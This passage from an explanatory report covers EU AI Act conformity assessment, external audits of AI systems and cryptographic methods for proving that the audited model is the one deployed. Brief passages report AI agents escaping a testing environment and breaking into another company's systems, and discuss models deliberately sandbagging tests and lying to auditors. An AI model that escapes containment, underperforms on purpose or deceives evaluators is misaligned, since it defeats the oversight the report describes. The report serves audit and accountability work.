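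Under Article 43, the Commission can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other uses in Annex III without a new law. It has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available. The power runs until August 2029 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. By that date, the Commission will have at most twenty months of experience with the rules in force.

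### Assessment by a notified body

The supplier of the sepsis tool follows the procedure in medical device law, and the notified body adds the AI Act's requirements to the same assessment. The notified body examines the quality system and technical documentation, and can get full access to the training, validation and test data when necessary. If it isn't satisfied with the supplier's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can inspect the trained model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable means have failed. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the supplier must retrain the model before applying again. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits.

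Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors can't help design or market high-risk AI, and it can't do consultancy that might compromise its judgement. But the provider chooses the notified body and pays it. To discourage shopping around, the provider must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. Medical device law now has similar safeguards, but notified bodies have missed serious problems in the past, including the fraudulent PIP breast implants.

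A certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for Annex III systems. The four-year limit affects only biometric systems, since no other Annex III system goes to a notified body. A bank's self-assessment has no expiry date. The provider can renew a certificate after a reassessment, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it sooner if the system no longer meets the requirements.

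Notified bodies that already assess medical devices have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Until then they can assess AI under their existing status, provided their national authority has already checked their independence and expertise. According to the amending regulation's recitals, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. The rules for AI in devices start about six months after the power expires. It is unclear whether a body whose application was still pending in August 2028 could issue certificates.

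### Declaration, CE marking and registration

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, lists the standards used and states that the provider alone is responsible for it. The supplier of the sepsis tool signs a single declaration covering both device law and the AI Act. All three providers must keep their declarations up to date and available to the authorities for ten years.

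The provider then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A buyer who sees a CE marking without a number therefore knows that the provider did the assessment itself.

Providers of Annex III systems also register them in the EU database. The public entry for the credit model will include the declaration, the instructions for use and a basic description of the model's inputs and logic, but no test results. A court must register its own use of the judges' tool, with a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment, and can't use a tool that the provider hasn't registered. The sepsis tool doesn't go into this database, but device law has its own register.

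Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are registered in a non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even there, the entry leaves out the system's inputs and logic, and the police don't have to submit a summary of their rights assessment. The exception doesn't cover tools for judges, so a defence lawyer could look up the entry for a court's research tool but not the one for a police force's risk-scoring tool.

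### What the bank, the court and the hospital must do

The bank and the court must each carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use their systems. Article 27 requires one from public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The bank, for example, might have to consider what happens to applicants with little credit history. Each organisation sends its results to the market surveillance authority but does not need approval. It may reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case, or one by the provider, which saves work but could miss local problems.

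Article 27 covers only Annex III systems, so a hospital using the sepsis tool doesn't need to carry out the assessment it requires unless the tool also has a listed use, such as triaging emergency patients. The same limit applies to the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Under the Act, lenders will have to tell loan applicants this, but hospitals won't have to tell most patients whom the sepsis tool assesses.

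All three users must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. Providers must monitor a system's performance after sale and immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it if it doesn't comply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

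### Changes after the assessment

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, a bank that retrains its model every month within limits it documented at the start doesn't need a new assessment. It would need one if it later added data from applicants' phones, which it hadn't planned to use, and the new data affected the model's accuracy or bias. The bank would also decide whether the change was substantial, so an authority might learn of it only by asking.

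An organisation that makes a substantial modification to someone else's system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. A hospital could do this by retraining the sepsis tool on its own patients in a way the supplier hadn't foreseen. Moving the alert threshold within a range the supplier had documented should not count as a substantial modification.

The same rule could apply to a court that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to help judges apply the law. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the court would become the provider and have to carry out the conformity assessment. The chatbot's maker would have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

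### Systems already on the market

Systems on the market before the rules apply can be largely exempt from them. Under Article 111, a bank that starts using a credit model on 1 December 2027 has no duty to assess it unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's recitals give "significant change" much the same meaning as "substantial modification".

The exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a credit model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical copies to other banks for years. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and delay improvements that would trigger an assessment.

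Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. That should cover the judges' tool, and perhaps a sepsis tool sold to public hospitals, but a private bank's credit model has no such deadline.

### Presumption of conformity and the missing standards

Requirements such as "accuracy" are too vague to test by themselves, so the Act relies on harmonised standards for the detail. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards bodies write it, and the Commission reviews it and cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that a manufacturer that relies on a cited standard is automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law. This presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Providers can show compliance in other ways, but then have to justify their own solutions.

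EN 18286, the quality management standard cited in October 2026, was the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Providers that follow it are presumed to comply only with Article 17(1), on the quality system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires them to write the technical documentation before launch and keep it current. A credit-model supplier that follows EN 18286 is therefore not presumed to have representative data, accurate scores or adequate human oversight.

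Those subjects are left to other standards. The European Commission's request for standards covers Articles 9 to 15, and in July CEN-CENELEC described EN 18286 as part of a broader suite still under development. If the other standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity.

The bank and the supplier of the judges' tool will assess their own systems whether or not standards exist, but while the standards are missing, they have to work out for themselves what counts as accurate enough. The sepsis tool needs a notified body in either case. Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, expects the lack of standards to make these bodies' assessments more complex.

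Who writes the standards is also disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't find out who the experts work for. The European Commission replied that it monitors the work closely, with seven officials registered as observers, but that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. In the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho supported the call for more openness. The dispute matters most for self-assessed systems, because the standard may be the only part of the assessment that the provider doesn't control.

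### Cost, delay and scarce assessors

The main objection to self-assessment is that the provider profits from a favourable result. A bank that has spent two years building a credit model is unlikely to judge it harshly, and a rejected applicant can't see the tests. Authorities can demand the documentation and logs, but only once they have a reason to investigate.

The usual defence is that outside assessment is expensive and that there aren't enough qualified assessors. There is some evidence for this in medical devices, where notified bodies already exist but doubt they will be ready. Their association, Team-NB, warns that they may all need fresh designation under the AI Act, and that this can't begin until the EU and member states adopt the necessary rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess every affected device before August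 2028. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for medical devices if policy doesn't change. Its members would benefit from easier designation, but they also know better than most how long it takes.

To ease such problems, the European Union postponed the rules by sixteen months for listed systems and by a year for AI in products. It cited delays in preparing standards and appointing national authorities. Industry groups mostly welcomed the postponement, and telecoms companies wanted the rules to wait until a year after the standards were in place. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, objected. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which could have weighed those savings against harm to borrowers, patients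 and others during the delay.

The Commission originally proposed that the rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other aids were ready, and no later than the present dates. The final law fixes the start at those latest dates. Companies can plan around them, but the rules will apply then even if the standards on accuracy and data are still missing.

The shortage of assessors is a good reason not to send every credit model and court tool to a notified body in 2027, but a weaker reason to leave them to self-assessment permanently, because assessors have little incentive to train for work that no law requires. The Commission could start smaller, since Article 43 lets it impose parts of the notified-body procedure without imposing all of it. For example, it could require an outsider to examine a bank's test data and repeat its main tests, without auditing the bank's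 whole quality system.

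## Carrying out the audit: access, documents and tests

External audits of a hospital's sepsis tool and a bank's credit model follow much the same order. The auditor agrees on a scope, rules out conflicts of interest and obtains access, then reads documents, interviews staff and runs tests. The findings, repairs and report come last. Much of the verdict depends on the early steps, because an auditor can't find faults in anything that the contract excludes or the supplier withholds.

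### Scope and independence

Besides a claim and criteria, an audit needs a scope, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines as the system or components included in the audit. For the sepsis tool, the scope should include the version, the alert threshold, the rule for muting repeat alerts and the wards that use it. The hospital also has to decide whether the auditor will study only the software or also how nurses respond to alerts.

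New York City left a similar question open in a 2021 law that requires employers to get bias audits of their hiring software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the rules require certain statistics by sex and race but don't settle whether the auditor examines the software alone or the whole hiring decision. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) says the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

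A company can also narrow the scope of its own audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried it out in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Their answers may all be correct, but a reader unaware of these limits could easily mistake the report for a full investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

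They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, keep consulting separate from auditing, and make the fee independent of the result. An auditor might still go easy on a client in the hope of repeat business, so it matters how much of the firm's income comes from that client. Other professions often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Before relying on a report, a hospital can ask what share of the auditor's fees came from the client, and should also ask who could edit the report or block its publication.

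### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorted access into types that most later work has adopted. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter cases into the system and examine the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documents and details of how people use the system.

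| Access | What it can reveal about the sepsis tool | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (alert or no alert) | How many cases it catches, and how many false alarms it raises, on patients the auditor chooses | The effect of a different threshold; whether the answers really come from the tool |
| Outputs with scores | The AUC; the effect of moving the threshold; whether a score of 30 means the same risk in different groups | Why the tool gave a particular score |
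| Weights and internal calculations | Which inputs drive the score; rare failures that ordinary test cases would miss | How accurate the tool is on this hospital's patients; why the developers made their choices |
| Training data, code and documents | Missing groups, flawed labels, overlap between training and test cases | How the finished model behaves, since the same data can produce very different models |
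| Deployment logs | Which version and settings ran, which alerts staff saw, and perhaps what they did next | Situations that haven't arisen yet; missed cases, unless the hospital links the logs to outcomes |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its weights to crash-testing the car and inspecting every component. It treats queries as the minimum for any meaningful audit, because only the trained model shows how the system behaves. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough, partly because nobody can try every possible input and partly because a supplier that knows the test can tailor the model's answers to it.

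Goyal and colleagues tested how much the extra access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries each could make and how much of the model's internals it could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. With all but the smaller auditing networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

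The result was very different when the auditor had to detect a developer that answered a query with the model's response to some other input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries it made. Access to all the model's internals raised the AUC to roughly 0.69 on average. The models were tiny and the data artificial, so the exact figures won't carry over to a hospital. But a yes-or-no prediction doesn't show which patient it belongs to, whereas an auditor can measure a gap between two averages from the outputs alone.

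An auditor who sends test cases to the supplier's server and gets back only "alert" or "no alert" has to trust that these are the tool's real answers. A hospital that runs the tool on its own patients has less reason to worry that the supplier has swapped them.

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an organisation that uses a supplier's model typically has the logs and settings but not the weights or training data. An auditor hired by a hospital therefore needs the supplier's consent to examine the weights or training data. That consent is much easier to get in the purchase contract than after something has gone wrong. Suppliers worry about trade secrets, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work in a secure environment where they can't copy the model and the supplier can't watch the tests. If a supplier still refuses access without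 a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### Documents and interviews

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a prototype that outside professionals could use on AI systems in any sector. They call it assurance because they reserve "audit" for checks on results, but it is an audit in the wider sense used here. Their "third party" is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This could include a colleague from another department, so a buyer should still run the independence check.

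The prototype starts with a responsibility matrix. The rows are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. The columns are stages in the system's life, from choosing the problem to monitoring the tool in use. Each cell records how much responsibility a group had at that stage. The auditor then finds a named person for each role and interviews them, spending longest on the stages for which they were most responsible. For the sepsis tool, these people might include the doctor who chose the definition of sepsis, the engineer who connected the patient records, a ward nurse and a patients' representative.

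Following the interview protocol, the auditor asks people what they thought the key questions were at each stage, what they were responsible for, and which tools or procedures they used. The auditor also collects the data, code, models and documents. If a nurse says that nobody ever explained the alerts, but the supplier's file contains a training plan, the auditor would look for attendance records or talk to other nurses.

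The auditor uses a maturity matrix to turn this material into ratings on 41 topics. Each topic gets one rating for process and one for outcome, on a scale of lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. On preventing harm, for instance, a team is lagging if it has never considered how to switch the tool off, and industry-leading if it has assigned that job to someone, tested the procedure and set up automatic warnings. The separate ratings show when a supplier has an excellent plan for switching the tool off but has never got it to work.

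The overall grade runs from 1 (inadequate access) to 4 (best practice). A single lagging topic limits the whole system to a 2. This prevents a supplier from making up for poor testing with good paperwork, but a tool with badly kept records could get the same grade as one that misses half its cases. A reader therefore needs the topic-by-topic table in the report template as well as the grade. The matrix contains no numerical pass marks, so the hospital still has to write its own claim.

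Two members of the research team tried the prototype on two real systems. One was a document-tagging tool that a large private firm had already retired. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. Leaders at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. One of its designers said nobody had been asking for it. A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

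These trials tested only half of the prototype. The researchers didn't examine either system's data, performance records or documentation. An audit with those gaps would probably get a 1 under their own grading rules. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and they didn't compare the prototype with another method, so an experienced auditor might have found the same problems without it. Some interviewees with no technical background struggled with the questions, and others couldn't say much about decisions made long ago or by people who had since left.

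Six outside experts mostly found the prototype complete and easy to learn, although they judged it largely from a short presentation. One thought it too general, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third party. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services. The prototype is a good checklist for interviews, but nobody has yet shown that it makes AI systems safer.

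### How many patients the test needs

Testers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated trials. Suppose the hospital requires the lower end of this range to be at least 80%. In the earlier hypothetical trial, the tool flagged 246 of 300 sepsis cases, or 82%. The interval runs from about 78% to 86%, so the tool would fail even if every time stamp were in order.

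A tool measured at 85% has five percentage points to spare. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give a formula for the number of sepsis cases that keeps the margin of error within those five points:

cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin² = 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 196

If 7% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs about 2,800 records to find 196 cases. Dutta and colleagues studied Massachusetts hospitals where about 3% of encounters met the research definition of sepsis. At that rate, the hospital would need more than twice as many records.

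But 196 cases are enough only if the tool scores at least 85% in the trial. A tool whose true sensitivity is 85% will fall below that by chance about half the time, and fail. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the hospital needs about 470 cases, or 6,700 records. This figure uses a slightly stricter method, which calculates the margin of error as if the true sensitivity were only 80%. By that method, a tool that scored 85% would need about 246 cases to pass instead of 196. With 470 cases, the tool has to catch at least 393 to pass, and a tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% would do that only about one time in forty.

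Under this rule a small trial mostly hurts the supplier, because a good tool can easily fail. If the measured figure only has to reach 80%, a small trial hurts the hospital instead. With 50 cases, a tool that really catches 75% would pass about one time in four. Riley warns in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many studies testing models on new data are too small to give reliable answers.

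Testing the tool's sensitivity within a patient group is harder still. Among 2,800 records, a group that makes up a tenth of patients would have about 20 sepsis cases. If the tool caught 17 of them, its sensitivity would again be 85%, but the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 69%. To show that the tool reaches 80% in that group too, the hospital needs 196 cases from the group, which means about 28,000 records in total. Few hospitals collect that many in six months. They could pool their data, but good results at one hospital might then hide poor results at another.

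An audit can find no gap between groups for at least three reasons, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN*. There may be no gap, the group may have been too small, or the auditor may have looked at the wrong features. They tested their diagnostic method on artificial patient data in which they knew the cause of every gap. The method was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong variables, it found none of 48 known causes, and nothing in its output showed that it had failed. An audit report should therefore state how large a gap the test could have detected in each group.

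### When a test finds no failures

Some failures are so serious that the hospital hopes to see none, such as a drafting assistant writing ten times the correct dose. If an auditor checks 300 drafts and finds no such error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ *n* when there are no failures in *n* cases.

The rule gives the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for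 drug safety, so the same assurance for a subgroup making up a tenth of patients would take about 300,000 cases in total.

A finding of no harm means little unless the search was thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who see no harm to consider how thorough their methods were, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the people checking the drafts overlook half of the dosing errors, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. Checking 30,000 drafts at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, and tired reviewers probably miss more errors. When failures are very rare, an auditor may learn more by trying to provoke them, or by checking that a pharmacist or a dose limit would stop an error from reaching a patient. Provoking a failure shows that it can happen, but not how often it happens in normal use.

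### How a good test result can mislead

Even a large test can give the wrong result if the supplier has already seen the test cases. The model may have learned the answers, and a high score is then weak evidence of how well it will work on new patients. The hospital can avoid this fairly easily by testing only on patients admitted after the supplier has fixed the version. When auditors have to reuse test questions, Brundage and colleagues want suppliers to promise not to keep them or train on them. They also suggest hiding distinctive markers among the questions, so that auditors can check later whether a model has learned them.

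The labels that a test treats as correct answers may record past decisions. A model trained to copy loan officers' approvals will do well in a test that counts those approvals as correct, including the biased ones. The health algorithm that treated low spending as a sign of good health had the same kind of fault, and Roy and colleagues note that its overall performance figures did not reveal it. More data of the same kind won't help, so the auditor has to compare the labels with something closer to the truth, for example by having doctors review a random sample of records, including those of patients nobody suspected of having sepsis.

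A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Under New York's hiring rules, auditors can't infer an applicant's missing race or sex, so they leave applicants who didn't state them out of that part of the analysis. If those applicants differ from the rest, the results won't represent everyone who applied. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it tested a sepsis tool only on patients with complete records. Doctors tend to order more tests for patients they are already worried about, so those patients would be overrepresented.

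A trial with hidden alerts doesn't test how nurses respond to them. If the tool catches 85% of cases and staff act in time on 70% of those alerts, only about 60% of patients with sepsis can benefit. Staff might also check other patients less carefully once they trust the tool, or give unnecessary antibiotics in response to false alarms. To measure these effects, the hospital needs a further trial in which nurses see the alerts, with a comparison group of similar wards that don't have them. Definitions of fairness can also conflict, most visibly in the courts, where a tool can pass one fairness test and fail another on the same data.

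### Language models

Large language models, which generate text, are harder to test than a tool that returns one score. The same question can produce different answers, so an auditor who asks it only once may miss a dangerous reply. If a chatbot gives bad advice on a particular question one time in fifty, the auditor has to ask that question about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. The auditor also needs a wide range of questions, because asking 100 questions 300 times each doesn't support the same conclusion as testing the chatbot on 30,000 different patients.

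Many of these models' tasks have no single correct answer. Two good discharge summaries, for example, can differ in almost every sentence. Auditors therefore need to have a scoring guide written before the test, and at least two clinicians should independently score some of the same summaries. If the clinicians often disagree, the average score is not very reliable. The auditor could use another AI model to score the remaining summaries, but only after checking its scores against the clinicians' scores.

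A model may also behave differently when a test doesn't look like normal use. Brundage and colleagues say auditors and companies should look together for, among other things, "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. Auditors can make test cases resemble real requests and compare the results with logs from actual use.

Looking inside a model is of limited help in detecting lies. In another of their experiments, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when four language models were lying. With full access and the most data, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. More access made the detectors worse at recognising some kinds of lie. An auditor who reports that a detector found no deception should therefore say which kinds it was trained to recognise.

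### Findings, remedies and the report

Suppose the sepsis tool catches 400 of 470 cases, or 85%, and the lower end of the interval is about 82%, so the tool meets the main claim. Among the 47 cases in cancer patients, it catches 33, or 70%, with an interval from about 57% to 83%. If the claim also required 80% sensitivity for this group, the auditor couldn't tell whether the tool had met it, because the interval includes values above and below 80%. The report should therefore allow a finding of "not shown" alongside "met" and "not met".

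The supplier should see a draft report and be able to correct factual errors. It might show, for instance, that the tool flagged five of the missed patients but the hospital's network lost the alerts. Brundage and colleagues want such objections and the auditor's replies recorded, and they want the supplier to comment only at fixed points so that it can't negotiate the conclusion.

In the prototype, recommendations come from the maturity matrix. A team rated basic on monitoring gets the description of an intermediate team as its next target, and the auditor checks on the following visit whether the team has met it. If the fault is in the model, the corrected model also needs a new test. For example, if the supplier lowers the alert threshold for cancer patients, the tool will catch more of their cases but raise more false alarms, and somebody has to measure both. The 47 old cases are no longer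 suitable for this test because the supplier chose the new threshold after seeing them.

The final report should state the audit's scope and any exclusions, the access the auditor had, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind them. Kim and colleagues' template also lists the people interviewed and the documents reviewed. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full version to the company's board and relevant executives, and sometimes to regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. Outsiders such as hospitals would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the sepsis tool, the summary should at least include the version and settings tested and the counts for each patient group, so that the hospital's statisticians can check the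 arithmetic and judge whether the patients resemble its own.

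## Showing that the certified system is the one in use

An audit report describes one version of a system, and the supplier may replace that version as soon as the audit ends. Certificates usually remain valid for longer than a version stays in use. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years and an EU certificate for AI in a medical device lasts up to five, but in late 2026 the leading AI companies are releasing new models every few weeks. A hospital assistant that drafts discharge summaries could go through many underlying models before its certificate expires.

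Providers can also save money with changes that customers don't see. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several: answering with a smaller model when traffic is heavy, storing the model's weights less precisely, shortening its hidden instructions, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes "fairwashing", in which a dishonest provider shows the auditor an unbiased model and uses a biased one on the public.

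Published fingerprints, tamper-evident logs, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can be used to show that the running system is the one that was certified. These methods differ enormously in cost, and the cheap ones are enough for many hospital and credit tools.

### Fingerprints of the model and the test

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single weight in a model produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A lender that publishes the hash of its credit model has made a cryptographic commitment, because it can't later pass off another file as the audited model. The auditor puts the hash in the report, and anyone with a copy of the file can recompute it and check that it matches the report.

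The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the decision. For a credit model, that includes the weights, the code that prepares applicants' data, and the cut-off for refusal. If the fingerprint covered only the weights, the lender could tighten the cut-off and refuse thousands more people without changing the fingerprint. For a chatbot, Song's commitment also covers the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each next word.

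The lender should commit to its model before it sees the test set, so that it can't tune the model to the test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into its protocol. The auditor chooses what to measure, the developer commits to the model, and then the auditor chooses the test data. The auditor can also publish a hash of the test set, which keeps the contents secret but makes it possible to check later that nobody swapped them after seeing the results. It's safest to add a long random number to the file before hashing it, because otherwise somebody could guess the contents of a small test set and use the hash to confirm the guess.

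Ordinary hashing takes almost no computing power, and comparing the hashes requires no trust in the lender. But matching hashes only show that the two files compared are identical, and the lender may be running a different file.

### Tamper-evident logs

The lender can keep a log to show which version ran on which day. Each entry might contain the date, the model's fingerprint, an application number, the score and the lender's digital signature. The log software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. Deleting, altering or reordering an old entry changes the root. The lender can prove that one entry is among a million by showing about 20 hashes.

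The lender could still rewrite the entire log and calculate a new root. The guarantee in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) therefore holds only if somebody exports and preserves the roots. A regulator or certifier could store one each day. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a log for AI policy decisions and describes it as only a local evidence mechanism, because it has no public service, outside witnesses or way to revoke keys. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a fuller system, with signed records of each step in preparing data and training a model, and a public list of known good fingerprints.

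Logs are cheap, but they require trusting the lender to record the truth. Song objects that a signed receipt comes from the same party that might be cheating. A lender could run an unaudited model and log the audited model's fingerprint every time, but this would leave a long signed record that a whistleblower or inspector could contradict.

### Attestation from secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip measures the software that starts in the enclave and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed result is called an attestation.

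*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs an entire audit this way on Amazon's cloud. The auditor and the model's owner first check an attestation that the enclave is running the published software. The owner then sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test, so neither sees what the other sent. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data. That statement goes into a public log.

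The same prototype covers the period after the audit. A user sends a question to a new enclave, which loads a model only if its fingerprint matches the audited model's. The user gets back the answer and an attestation that links the answer to the question, the model and the audit score.

The researchers used a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The enclave was also about 100 times slower. Most of the difference arose because this type of enclave runs only on general-purpose processors, and the team thinks GPUs with secure hardware could cut the overhead to about five times. The cost was $2.61 on the same number of processor cores outside the enclave. This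 is the better comparison for most credit models, which are small enough not to need a GPU, and doubling a tiny computing bill shouldn't deter a lender.

Compression also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge, from 58.9% to 51.4% for the enclave version. The protocol lets a company audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the first came from the second. But the two can score differently, so a careful certifier would insist on testing the version that users get.

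Attestation requires everyone to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, for example by reading secrets from side effects of the computation, and Schnabl and colleagues allow for revoking enclave software when somebody finds a flaw. Running the audit on two makers' chips would make a result harder to fake, but the model and the test would leak if either chip's security failed. Attestation also covers only what happens inside the enclave. A lender could run the audited model there but make its real decisions on another machine, so the relying party needs an attestation for each decision.

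### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The provider proves mathematically that the model it committed to produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing anything about the weights.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The prover first rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers. Many of these are very long sums, because neural networks mostly multiply and add. A method called sumcheck reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In each round the verifier issues a random challenge, and the prover must give an answer that fits the previous one. A prover who lied about the total would almost certainly fail to keep the answers consistent, because nobody can predict the challenges. The verifier then checks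 the last answer against the commitment to the weights. For calculations that aren't simple sums and products, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to certify that a private model had reached a stated accuracy or fairness score. For large language models, generating these proofs was too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

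By November 2026 proofs were much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports its main figures. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a rival the same month. zkLLMPoT, a system by Liang and colleagues, proves a test score instead of a reply.

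| | FlashProve | Sable | zkLLMPoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A reply came from the committed model | A reply came from the committed model | The committed model got a stated score |
| Largest model | 400 billion weights | 32 billion | 13 billion |
| Time on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Overhead | 70–95 times the normal GPU time | 41–50 times the normal running time | Not reported |
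| Time to check | About 17 seconds | 19 seconds | Under half a second |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes, by design |

A Sable proof costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which is affordable for a loan decision. However, Sable does not keep a model's weights secret, so it is limited to models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

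FlashProve keeps the weights secret but checks less of each reply. According to Solberg, by default it proves only one token, the model's top choice for the next token, and it can't detect whether the provider cut a reply short. A cheaper model will often choose the same next token, so a check on one token could miss the substitution. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. Solberg has an interest in pointing out these limits, though he also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and a computer-checked proof of its protocol. FlashProve's team tested the code that runs the protocol but did not prove it correct, so a bug could still let a false proof through.

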